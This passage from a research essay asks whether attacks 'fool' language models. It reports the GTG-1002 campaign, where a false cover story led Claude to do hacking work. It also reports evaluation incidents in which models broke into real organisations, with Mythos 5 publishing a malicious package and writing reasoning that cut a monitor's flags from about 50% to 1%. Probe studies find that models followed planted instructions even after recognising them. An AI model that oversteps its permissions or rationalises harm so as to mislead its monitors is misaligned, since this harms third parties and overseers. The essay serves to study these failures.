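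When Haiku refused the harmless question, it wrote that it doesn't give advice about "creating" explosives. The graph suggests that it wrote "creating" because it had already started a refusal and had to name a bomb-related activity that it would plausibly refuse to help with, rather than because it misunderstood the question. Chen and Lindsey tested this by suppressing the features for refusing, and the continuation changed to "bomb detection", which describes the question accurately. When they instead suppressed the features that promote the word "bomb", Haiku completed the refusal with a different topic, identifying or detecting particular people. The correct description of the request therefore seems to have been available to the model even when its answer was wrong.

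Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The notes also describe a feature that appeared to be specific to making bombs in the examples Anthropic displayed. But when Chen and Lindsey tried more varied prompts, it responded more strongly to a question about the slang meaning of "bomb" than to a request to make one. Labels in the successful case could be misleading for the same reason, although activating the "make a bomb" and general bomb features had different effects, which suggests that the distinction between them is real.

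### Later methods

Automated tools can now help group and label features. *ADAG* (2026) applied one to a jailbreak that makes Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical advice. It changed the activity of one group of features at a time, generated 50 answers for each change, and had another model judge whether the advice was harmful. Suppressing one group prevented harmful answers, but that group seemed responsible for following instructions in general. An intervention can therefore stop an attack without affecting anything that represents harm.

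The Jacobian lens may offer a more direct way to look for a hidden word in newer models. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). It measures the average effect of internal activity on later outputs to identify the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" (*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Researchers could apply the lens at the end of a hidden-word prompt, before the model writes anything. If "bomb" appeared, that would be evidence against the letter-by-letter account for that model. If it didn't, the model could still represent the word in a form that the lens doesn't detect, since most of a model's processing, Gurnee and colleagues argue, takes place outside the concepts it is ready to express.

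## False pretexts and planted instructions in deployed systems

Haiku seems to have written the hidden word without believing anything false. "Deceived" fits better when a prompt contains a false claim, for example about who the user is or what the work is for. Attackers made such claims in a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

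### The cover story in the GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the attackers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

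The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presented the campaign as defensive testing. Security firms break into their clients' systems with permission, so much of the work could have been acceptable if the story had been true. As in the lock example, any mistake Claude made would then be about the user rather than about harm. Some persuasive rewrites lower a harmfulness score, but the score might not reveal a mistake of this kind.

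The operators' software also split the campaign into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude. Anthropic writes that each task looked legitimate on its own and that Claude worked "without access to the broader malicious context". This describes ignorance more than false belief, since an instance that only checks whether a password works may represent nothing about the campaign. Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of splitting the work from the effect of the cover story.

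However, splitting the work can't have hidden everything from Claude. In the attack on one technology company, Claude searched databases for proprietary information and sorted what it found by intelligence value. A genuine defensive test might include breaking into a database, but it is harder to see why it would need the contents sorted this way. Either Claude didn't recognize that this cast doubt on the cover story, or it did and continued.

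Anthropic writes that the operators "convinced" Claude, which implies a false belief, but also that they "induced" and "manipulated" it, neither of which does. It calls the method "role-play", although the operators were playing the part, not the model, as it would in a persona prompt. The full report doesn't use "tricked" or "deceived", but the law firm Paul, Weiss wrote in its summary that the group had "tricked" Claude into thinking that Claude itself was a cybersecurity firm.

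Anthropic had access to its own usage records, so it is well placed to report what the operators claimed and what Claude did. The conclusion that the claim convinced Claude is an inference. The company published no transcripts or hidden states from the campaign, and no test of whether Claude would have refused the same tasks without the cover story. The story may have changed how Claude represented the operators, but Claude might have done many of the routine-looking tasks without it.

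### A false statement without a deceiver

A prompt can also mislead a model by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

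Nobody deceived these models in the traditional sense, because nobody meant to cause a false belief. But the false prompt may still have led the models to represent their situation wrongly, and that may explain the attacks. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation, writing that Claude had acted under a "false belief" that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. The press repeated this, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) described one model as "believing it was part of a simulation".

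In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and withdrew the strong claims about belief. The company acknowledged that it had based those claims solely on what Claude said it believed. For the new assessment, researchers edited the evidence shown to the models and restarted them from chosen points in the transcripts. The table shows the results.

| Model | How its written reasoning described the targets | Effect of changing the evidence |
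|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated, with brief doubts | Realistic details increased its stated doubts but didn't deter it; an explicit statement that a host was live mostly did |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped in every rerun when researchers inserted a statement in its reasoning that the target was real |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Signs that the target was real made no difference; signs that access was forbidden did |
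| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise, but never simulated | Not tested |

Only two of the four models treated their targets as simulated. Opus 4.7 may instead have been wrong about having permission. When researchers interrupted it with questions, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. It acted against the company's system in about 69% of unmodified reruns, and in about 67% after researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. The assumption of permission therefore seems to have mattered, but it was careless, since Opus 4.7 always conceded that it had no permission when researchers asked who had granted it.

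The internal research model is the most plausible case of a false belief explaining an attack. It spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a replica. In the original run, it stopped after recognising a real company, which Anthropic initially presented as an encouraging sign about newer models. But only 5.5% of reruns from that point stopped within ten actions, and none did when researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one. Inserting a statement that the target was real raised the rate to 100%, while a neutral insertion raised it only to 14%. The inserted statement may have worked partly because models tend to stay consistent with their own text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of belief.

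### Whether Mythos 5 believed its own explanation

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and unacceptable. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the certificates that secured its connections, although these were genuine.

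Anthropic showed each output that Mythos 5 had received to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1% of them that way. Anthropic takes this gap as evidence that the model's reasoning was biased.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the copies didn't see the earlier context, including the assurance that there was no internet. Suppose this assurance made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each output was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After one output, a simulation would still be about 50 times as likely. But after seven independent outputs, the real internet would be slightly more likely, since $2^7 = 128$. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, so the false assurance excuses its early judgements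 better than its later ones. The outputs weren't independent, though, and a good simulation would also produce realistic outputs.

The reruns raise more doubt about whether a false belief drove the attack. When realistic details were added just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without the details. When an added line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Perhaps it acts unless it is almost certain that the harm is real, in which case its tolerance for risk explains more of the attack than its false belief does.

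Mythos 5's answers to questions don't settle what it believed. Normally, 13% of its answers acknowledged possible harm, compared with 27% when researchers described the question as a private note. Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which produce written descriptions of hidden states. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation, these descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The tool sometimes invents content, and Anthropic considers this result only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

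Mythos 5's explanation did affect another model. A monitoring system based on Opus 4.8 flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the written reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning. The actions were the same in both cases, so the false story clearly changed the monitor's verdicts, whatever Mythos 5 itself represented. The GTG-1002 report has no comparison of this kind.

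### Limits of incident reports

Incidents are reported only when something goes wrong and somebody notices. The GTG-1002 report doesn't include similar cover stories that Claude rejected, so it can't show how often such stories work. The searches for misconfigured evaluations have a similar problem, because a model that recognised a real system and left it alone wouldn't have caused an incident. The first search covered about 141,000 runs and missed the fourth case. A later search started from 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity, but it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan.

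Developers also have an interest in how people interpret these cases, because a model's training looks less to blame if an attacker or a faulty prompt misled the model. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its September assessment is more credible partly because it reached a less flattering conclusion, but Anthropic chose the tests. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to the transcripts and to its staff.

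Outsiders can check only a small part of the evidence. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can examine the model's stated reasons but not its hidden states. Other language models graded the outputs to produce many of the percentages, and Anthropic advises more caution about absolute rates than about differences between conditions.

Recreating an incident doesn't fully solve the problem. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and in all of these it described the environment, or the people in it, as fake. But this time the description was correct, so these runs can't show how a false belief affects the model's actions.

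### Planted instructions and the identity of the speaker

A planted instruction may cause a model to mistake who is speaking. This error is hard to measure because text in the user's turn of an ordinary conversation also sounds like a user, so a probe could learn the style of the text instead of its source.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* avoids this problem by training probes on identical passages of web text placed in each of five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, its answer, and tool output. Only the role markers differ. For a token with hidden state $h_t$, the probe estimates

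$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t).$$

The researchers then took user messages from 200 real conversations and marked them as tool output. In four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, average Userness was still 76% to 88%, and the probability assigned to tool output never exceeded 20%.

Userness also predicted which attacks would succeed. The researchers planted the same instruction in web pages that agents had to summarise, and varied the text around it. Across 1,000 attempts, the agents obeyed the instruction in 2% of those in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of those in the group with the highest. The relationship held even among attempts that claimed the same source for the instruction.

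The model seems to misrepresent who is speaking, because an internal state that normally tracks the speaker is wrong and predicts what the model does. However, the probe has to divide its probability among five roles, so it can't register "tool output that sounds like a user". The model may still encode the role markers in another direction. The surrounding text could also raise Userness and separately make the model more likely to comply. Steering along the user direction while keeping the text fixed would test whether the error causes the model to obey.

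Models can misidentify the source of text even when there is no attacker. The same probes rated text as less system-like the later it appeared, and adding genuine system markers made no difference. Attackers may therefore be exploiting a general unreliability in how models identify the source of text.

### Recognising an injection and following it

A model could also represent an instruction as suspicious and follow it anyway. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five internal signals in two open models, Qwen 3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. They tested each model on 1,000 harmless inputs and 2,000 planted instructions, which they split into those the model followed and those it didn't. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each group from the harmless inputs.

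| What the signal measures | Qwen, followed | Qwen, not followed | Gemma, followed | Gemma, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attack-related concepts (Jacobian lens) | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention shifting away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Planted text resembling the system role | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
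| Exposure to an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

The first two signals detected failed attacks better than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model may easily recognise and reject an obvious injection, while a subtler one may be harder to recognise and still influence the answer. The last signal doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Its probe also learned to detect that an injection was present, but it detected successful attacks better than failed ones.

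The two groups of attacks also had different wording. Of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, 234 came from one method of strengthening failed attacks, so some signals may reflect that method's wording. Only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen came from that method, so its wording can't explain the whole pattern.

A study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, which Gupta and Tembey summarise, gives more direct evidence that recognition isn't enough. It examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. This figure isn't an attack success rate, because a model that takes no defensive action doesn't necessarily obey the attacker.

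## Whether wording changes public views of model safety

Anthropic withdrew its claim that Claude had acted on a "false belief" because the only evidence was Claude's own account. Critics of describing models in human terms also object that such language misleads readers even when the facts presented are the same. Saying that someone "fooled" a model might lead people to overestimate how much the model normally understands. It might also shift blame from the developer to the model or the attacker. Survey experiments can test both predictions.

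### Arguments for and against human terms

Saying that a cover story "fooled" a model is brief and often helps people predict the model's behaviour well. They can guess, for example, that it would have refused without the story. A description in terms of token probabilities is much harder to use this way. Human terms can also help people operate a model. *AnthroScore* (2024), which introduces a measure of human-like language, notes that prompts such as "Imagine you are" a certain kind of person improve performance on many tasks. Bender and Inie (2026), who oppose such language, still call metaphors "helpful shortcuts" in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* and accept that technical descriptions mean little to the average user.

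The case against such wording goes back to at least 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", which he called wishful mnemonics. He suggested that they use a name like "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that the code implemented some part of understanding. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extends the criticism to benchmarks. Researchers name a test after the skill they hope it measures, and a high score then leads to headlines about computers that read better than people. Zhao and colleagues' "belief" score could be another example, since calling it "G0034" would not change the information it provides.

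The fullest recent version of the argument is *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, a 2026 paper by Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender. According to a blog summary by Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, the paper sorts human-like language into eight categories:

- cognition
- products of cognition, such as skills
- emotion
- communication
- agency
- human roles, such as "tutor"
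- names and pronouns
- biological metaphors

The paper warns of misplaced trust, unclear accountability and greater harm to some groups of people. It also warns that people who see a system do one task well may overestimate its ability at others, for example by taking health advice from a program because it writes fluently. It suggests, for example, replacing "model mistakes" with "model errors" and "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT".

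The word "fooled" fits this criticism slightly awkwardly. Bender and Inie argue that words for mental failures, such as "ignore", are misleading too, because something can only ignore what it could have noticed. By the same reasoning, "fooled" implies that the model could have got it right. But the word also describes a failure, so readers might conclude that the model is gullible and trust it less. Bender and Inie's argument doesn't establish which effect would be larger.

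Neutral wording also has a drawback. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's advice to replace "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer". The equivalent for a jailbreak might be "the prompt caused the model to output instructions that it normally withholds". That describes almost any jailbreak that extracts instructions, so it leaves out whether the model misjudged the request or registered the harm and complied anyway, a difference researchers can partly measure.

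### Whom a sentence holds responsible

Bender and Inie argue that language presenting a system as an agent hides the people who build and use it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies this argument to law and policy. The commentary argues that a rule referring to AI "making a decision" makes it harder to distinguish a system producing an output from an institution choosing to act on it. It recommends that statutes reserve "decide" for people and institutions and name the developer, deployer or contractor responsible for each step, though it accepts that human terms may be harmless in everyday conversation. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (2026), written for the advocacy group EPIC, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji go further, arguing that such language lets large technology companies control the debate about regulation.

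Jailbreaks differ from most of these examples because they have a human culprit. "An attacker fooled the model" names the attacker and makes the model sound like a victim, but it omits the developer, who trained the model and chose its safeguards. "An attacker bypassed the safeguards" also omits the developer, but it doesn't attribute a mental state to the model. "The company's safeguards failed" mentions the developer. So if readers of the first sentence blame the developer less, the cause could be its subject rather than the word "fooled".

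### An experiment with matched texts

Critics have mostly assumed that human-like wording changes what readers think. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 people in the United States who had no background in computer science. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The researchers recruited 900 people through Prolific, an online panel, and excluded those who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

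Four of the five groups read fairly neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in either a human-like version or a less human-like one. To make a text less human-like, Hou and colleagues replaced verbs associated with people or rewrote sentences so that people used the system instead of the system acting by itself. For example, they changed a statement that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do" to say that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth group read alarming articles about AI risk, included to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views.

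Three of the topics relate to model safety. Participants read short scenarios in which the use of AI led to harm, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. They also rated their agreement with statements about humans losing control of AI, and rated how far testing can prevent problems such as harmful use. Other questions covered AI's effect on society and whether it would match or replace human workers.

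Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be if the wording had an effect and if it had none:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \text{effect})}{p(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}.$$

The inverse, $BF_{01}$, measures support for no effect. If $BF_{01}$ is 5, the results are five times as probable without an effect as with one. The researchers treated values below 3 as inconclusive and values above 10 as strong evidence. The table gives $BF_{01}$ for the comparison between the two wordings.

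| Outcome | Articles about language models | Both technologies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 2.64 | 6.67 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 4.91 | 6.36 |
| Responsibility of the AI system | 2.82 | 7.32 |
| Loss of human control | 1.94 | 7.14 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 3.08 | 7.96 |
| AI's impact on society | 6.64 | 8.21 |
| Whether AI will match human teachers | 0.63 | 1.78 |

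In the combined analysis, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the question about teachers. The results for language models alone are more relevant to jailbreaks but less certain. They favoured no effect for seven outcomes, but were inconclusive on how much readers blamed the AI system and how much they worried about losing control, so the wording could still have affected those two.

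The combined figures look stronger partly because they include more people and partly because they average over two technologies. If wording affects views of chatbots but not of recommendation systems, the average would understate the effect on views of chatbots. Hou and colleagues tested whether the technologies differed, but most results were inconclusive.

### How much the null results rule out

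A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. For the questions about safety testing, Hou and colleagues assumed a real effect would typically be around half a point on a five-point scale. When they halved this, $BF_{01}$ for the language model articles fell from 3.08 to 1.69, which is inconclusive. A hypothesis that predicts only small effects is harder to distinguish from one that predicts none.

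In raw scores, confidence in safety testing rose by 0.18 points among readers of the articles that described language models in human-like terms and by 0.27 among readers of the other version. Based on a rough calculation from the published p-value, the true difference could plausibly lie between −0.25 and 0.07 points. That range excludes a very large effect, but a quarter of a point could matter if it applied to millions of readers.

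The alarming articles reduced people's confidence in safety testing by 0.32 points ($BF_{10}$ = 36.87) and made their views of AI's effect on society 0.40 points less positive ($BF_{10}$ = 147,324). The questions about testing differed between the before and after surveys, but this is unlikely to explain the fall in confidence, because confidence rose in all four of the other groups.

This check was less successful for responsibility. The alarming articles didn't clearly change how people ranked the user, the developer or the AI system, so the experiment didn't show that its measure of blame could detect a change. Rankings are also fairly insensitive, because someone who came to blame the developer much less, but still more than the AI system, would give the same ranking as before. At the start, every group ranked the user as most responsible on average and the AI system as least.

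Agreement with the statements about loss of control fell in all five groups, probably because the statements in the second survey were more extreme. For example, a statement in the first survey was that humans may become overly reliant on AI, while one in the second was that they may be unable to turn it off. Agreement fell by only 0.14 points after the alarming articles, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points after the others. The alarming articles may therefore have increased worry about losing control, even though the before-and-after test was inconclusive.

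Hou and colleagues conclude that an article's substance may matter more than its style. Their results suggest this, but the alarming articles differed from the others in both substance and style. One described a test in which Claude threatened to blackmail an executive, and the researchers left the article's language unedited. A version with the same alarming content but less human-like wording would have shown whether the wording contributed to the effect.

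Participants also wrote a short description of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, before and after reading. The articles that described language models in human-like terms didn't lead people to use more human-like language ($BF_{01}$ = 17.96), while the alarming articles seemed to. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for the alarming articles' effect strong, but the Bayes factor they report, 2.671, is below their own threshold of 3.

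The participants had already spent years hearing about AI in human terms, and 89% had used a chatbot, so a few more pages may have made little difference to their views in either direction. Both versions of the articles also kept the term "AI", which Bender and Inie consider one of the more misleading ones. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that effects could be too small for their sample to detect, or build up over time. Their participants were also younger than the general population, with 61% aged 18 to 39.

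### Trust in products

An earlier experiment tested whether human-like wording affects trust. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two tutoring apps, and wrote two descriptions of each product, one in human terms and one plainer. All 954 participants saw every pair, with one randomly selected product described in human terms and the other plainly. They then chose the product they would trust more for themselves, the one that would give its users better output, or both.

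Overall, participants were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like description. The combination of product type and type of human-like language seemed to matter more than human-like language in general. Participants said they had considered what was at stake, picked the less bad option, or preferred human involvement. Age was the only demographic factor associated with a preference for one style.

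Asking people to choose between two different products makes a small effect of wording hard to see. Suppose 90% of people prefer a particular tutoring app whatever its description says. The wording can then change the choices of only the remaining 10%. The method also measures relative trust, so it can't show whether a description made people trust both products too much.

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then asked them to evaluate three scenarios and answer questions about accepting the technology. "Trustworthy" is arguably the more human term, because we rely on machines but trust people. Hou and colleagues report that the label made no overall difference to people's judgements, although its effect may depend on the outcome.

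These experiments make it less likely that human-like wording reliably increases trust. They provide little evidence about the effect of the word "fooled", because nearly all the language in them is neutral or flattering, and a description of a security failure could affect trust differently.

### The metaphors that people choose

People also bring their own comparisons to what they read. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". They collected 11,790 valid answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and grouped most of them into 20 common metaphors. To measure how human-like each answer was, they adapted the method from *AnthroScore*. A language model estimates how likely various pronouns would be in place of "AI", and the score is

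$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}.$$

"AI is a teacher" gets a positive score because "he is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". If "he" and "she" had a combined probability of 0.6 and "it" had 0.2, the score would be $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

Over the period, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer. The common metaphors and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence together accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% in their willingness to use it. But the study didn't assign metaphors at random, so people who already trusted AI may have chosen friendlier ones.

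The details also suggest that people don't necessarily trust AI more when they describe it in human terms. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, although a thief is a person. Women tended to use more human-like metaphors than men, yet they may trust AI less. A description can therefore make a system sound both human and dangerous or incompetent, as "fooled" might.

Wording could also affect what people want done about a problem. Cheng and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people who read about a city's crime as a "virus" were more likely to favour rehabilitation than people who read about it as a "beast". Similarly, a report that an attacker "deceived" a model might make readers want to punish the attacker, while a report that the safeguards "failed" might make them want stricter product testing. Either could happen without changing how much readers think the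 model understands.

### Human-like design

Inie and colleagues distinguish describing a system in human terms from designing it to seem human, for instance by giving it a name or having it call itself "I". Both may influence people, but evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other. A chatbot's manner affects its users during a conversation, whereas a news report about a jailbreak also reaches people who have never used the model.

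In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had either a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, either the name "David" or a bot name with a number, and either a friendly or a machine-like writing style. Writing style had the largest effect on how human the adviser seemed, at 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, while the name had almost no effect.

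These design choices had no significant direct effect on trust, either as confidence in the adviser's competence or as an emotional bond with it. But people who perceived the adviser as more human trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.59 for the two kinds of trust. Reani and colleagues infer that an adviser that seems more human can make a recommended investment feel less risky because people trust its competence more.

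That inference relies on differences between people that the experiment didn't control. People who tend to trust chatbots may also tend to see them as human. The overall relationship went slightly the other way, since people who found the adviser more human rated the investment as a little riskier (a correlation of 0.10). Participants also rated the risk of losing money on an investment rather than the risk that a model will help an attacker.

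### Testing descriptions of a jailbreak

None of these experiments varied the description of a jailbreak. An experiment could do this by giving all participants the same account of an incident except for the sentences that explain what happened. It should vary the subject of those sentences separately from whether they attribute a belief to the model, because either could affect blame.

| Subject | Attributes a belief to the model | Doesn't attribute a belief |
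|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The attacker deceived the model into giving the instructions. | The attacker bypassed the model's safeguards and obtained the instructions. |
| Model | The model believed the attacker's story and gave the instructions. | The model complied with the attacker's request and gave the instructions. |
| Developer | The developer released a model that the attacker deceived into giving the instructions. | The developer released a model whose safeguards the attacker bypassed to obtain the instructions. |

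"Complied" is also a human-like verb, but it leaves open what the model recognised. If blame differs between the rows and not between the columns, the choice of subject caused the difference. Participants should rate the blame of the attacker, the developer and the model on separate scales, so that the answers can show a change even when the ranking of the three stays the same. They should also say how well they think the model recognises harmful requests in general, which would test directly whether "deceived" makes people overrate its understanding.

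The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each side of a comparison needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For a small effect of 0.1 standard deviations, that is about 1,570 readers per column of the table, or just over 3,100 in total. Hou and colleagues' two language model groups had 175 and 162 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. A follow-up after several weeks of similar articles would help test whether small effects accumulate.

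The experiment could also measure whether the wording makes readers more or less accurate, by using attacks for which researchers have evidence from inside the model. One incident could involve a persona prompt that left the model's harm signal intact, and another a rewritten request that the model represented as harmless. Readers would say whether the model had registered the harm before it answered. If "deceived" leads more people to answer no in both cases, it makes readers less accurate about the persona prompt but more accurate about the rewritten request.
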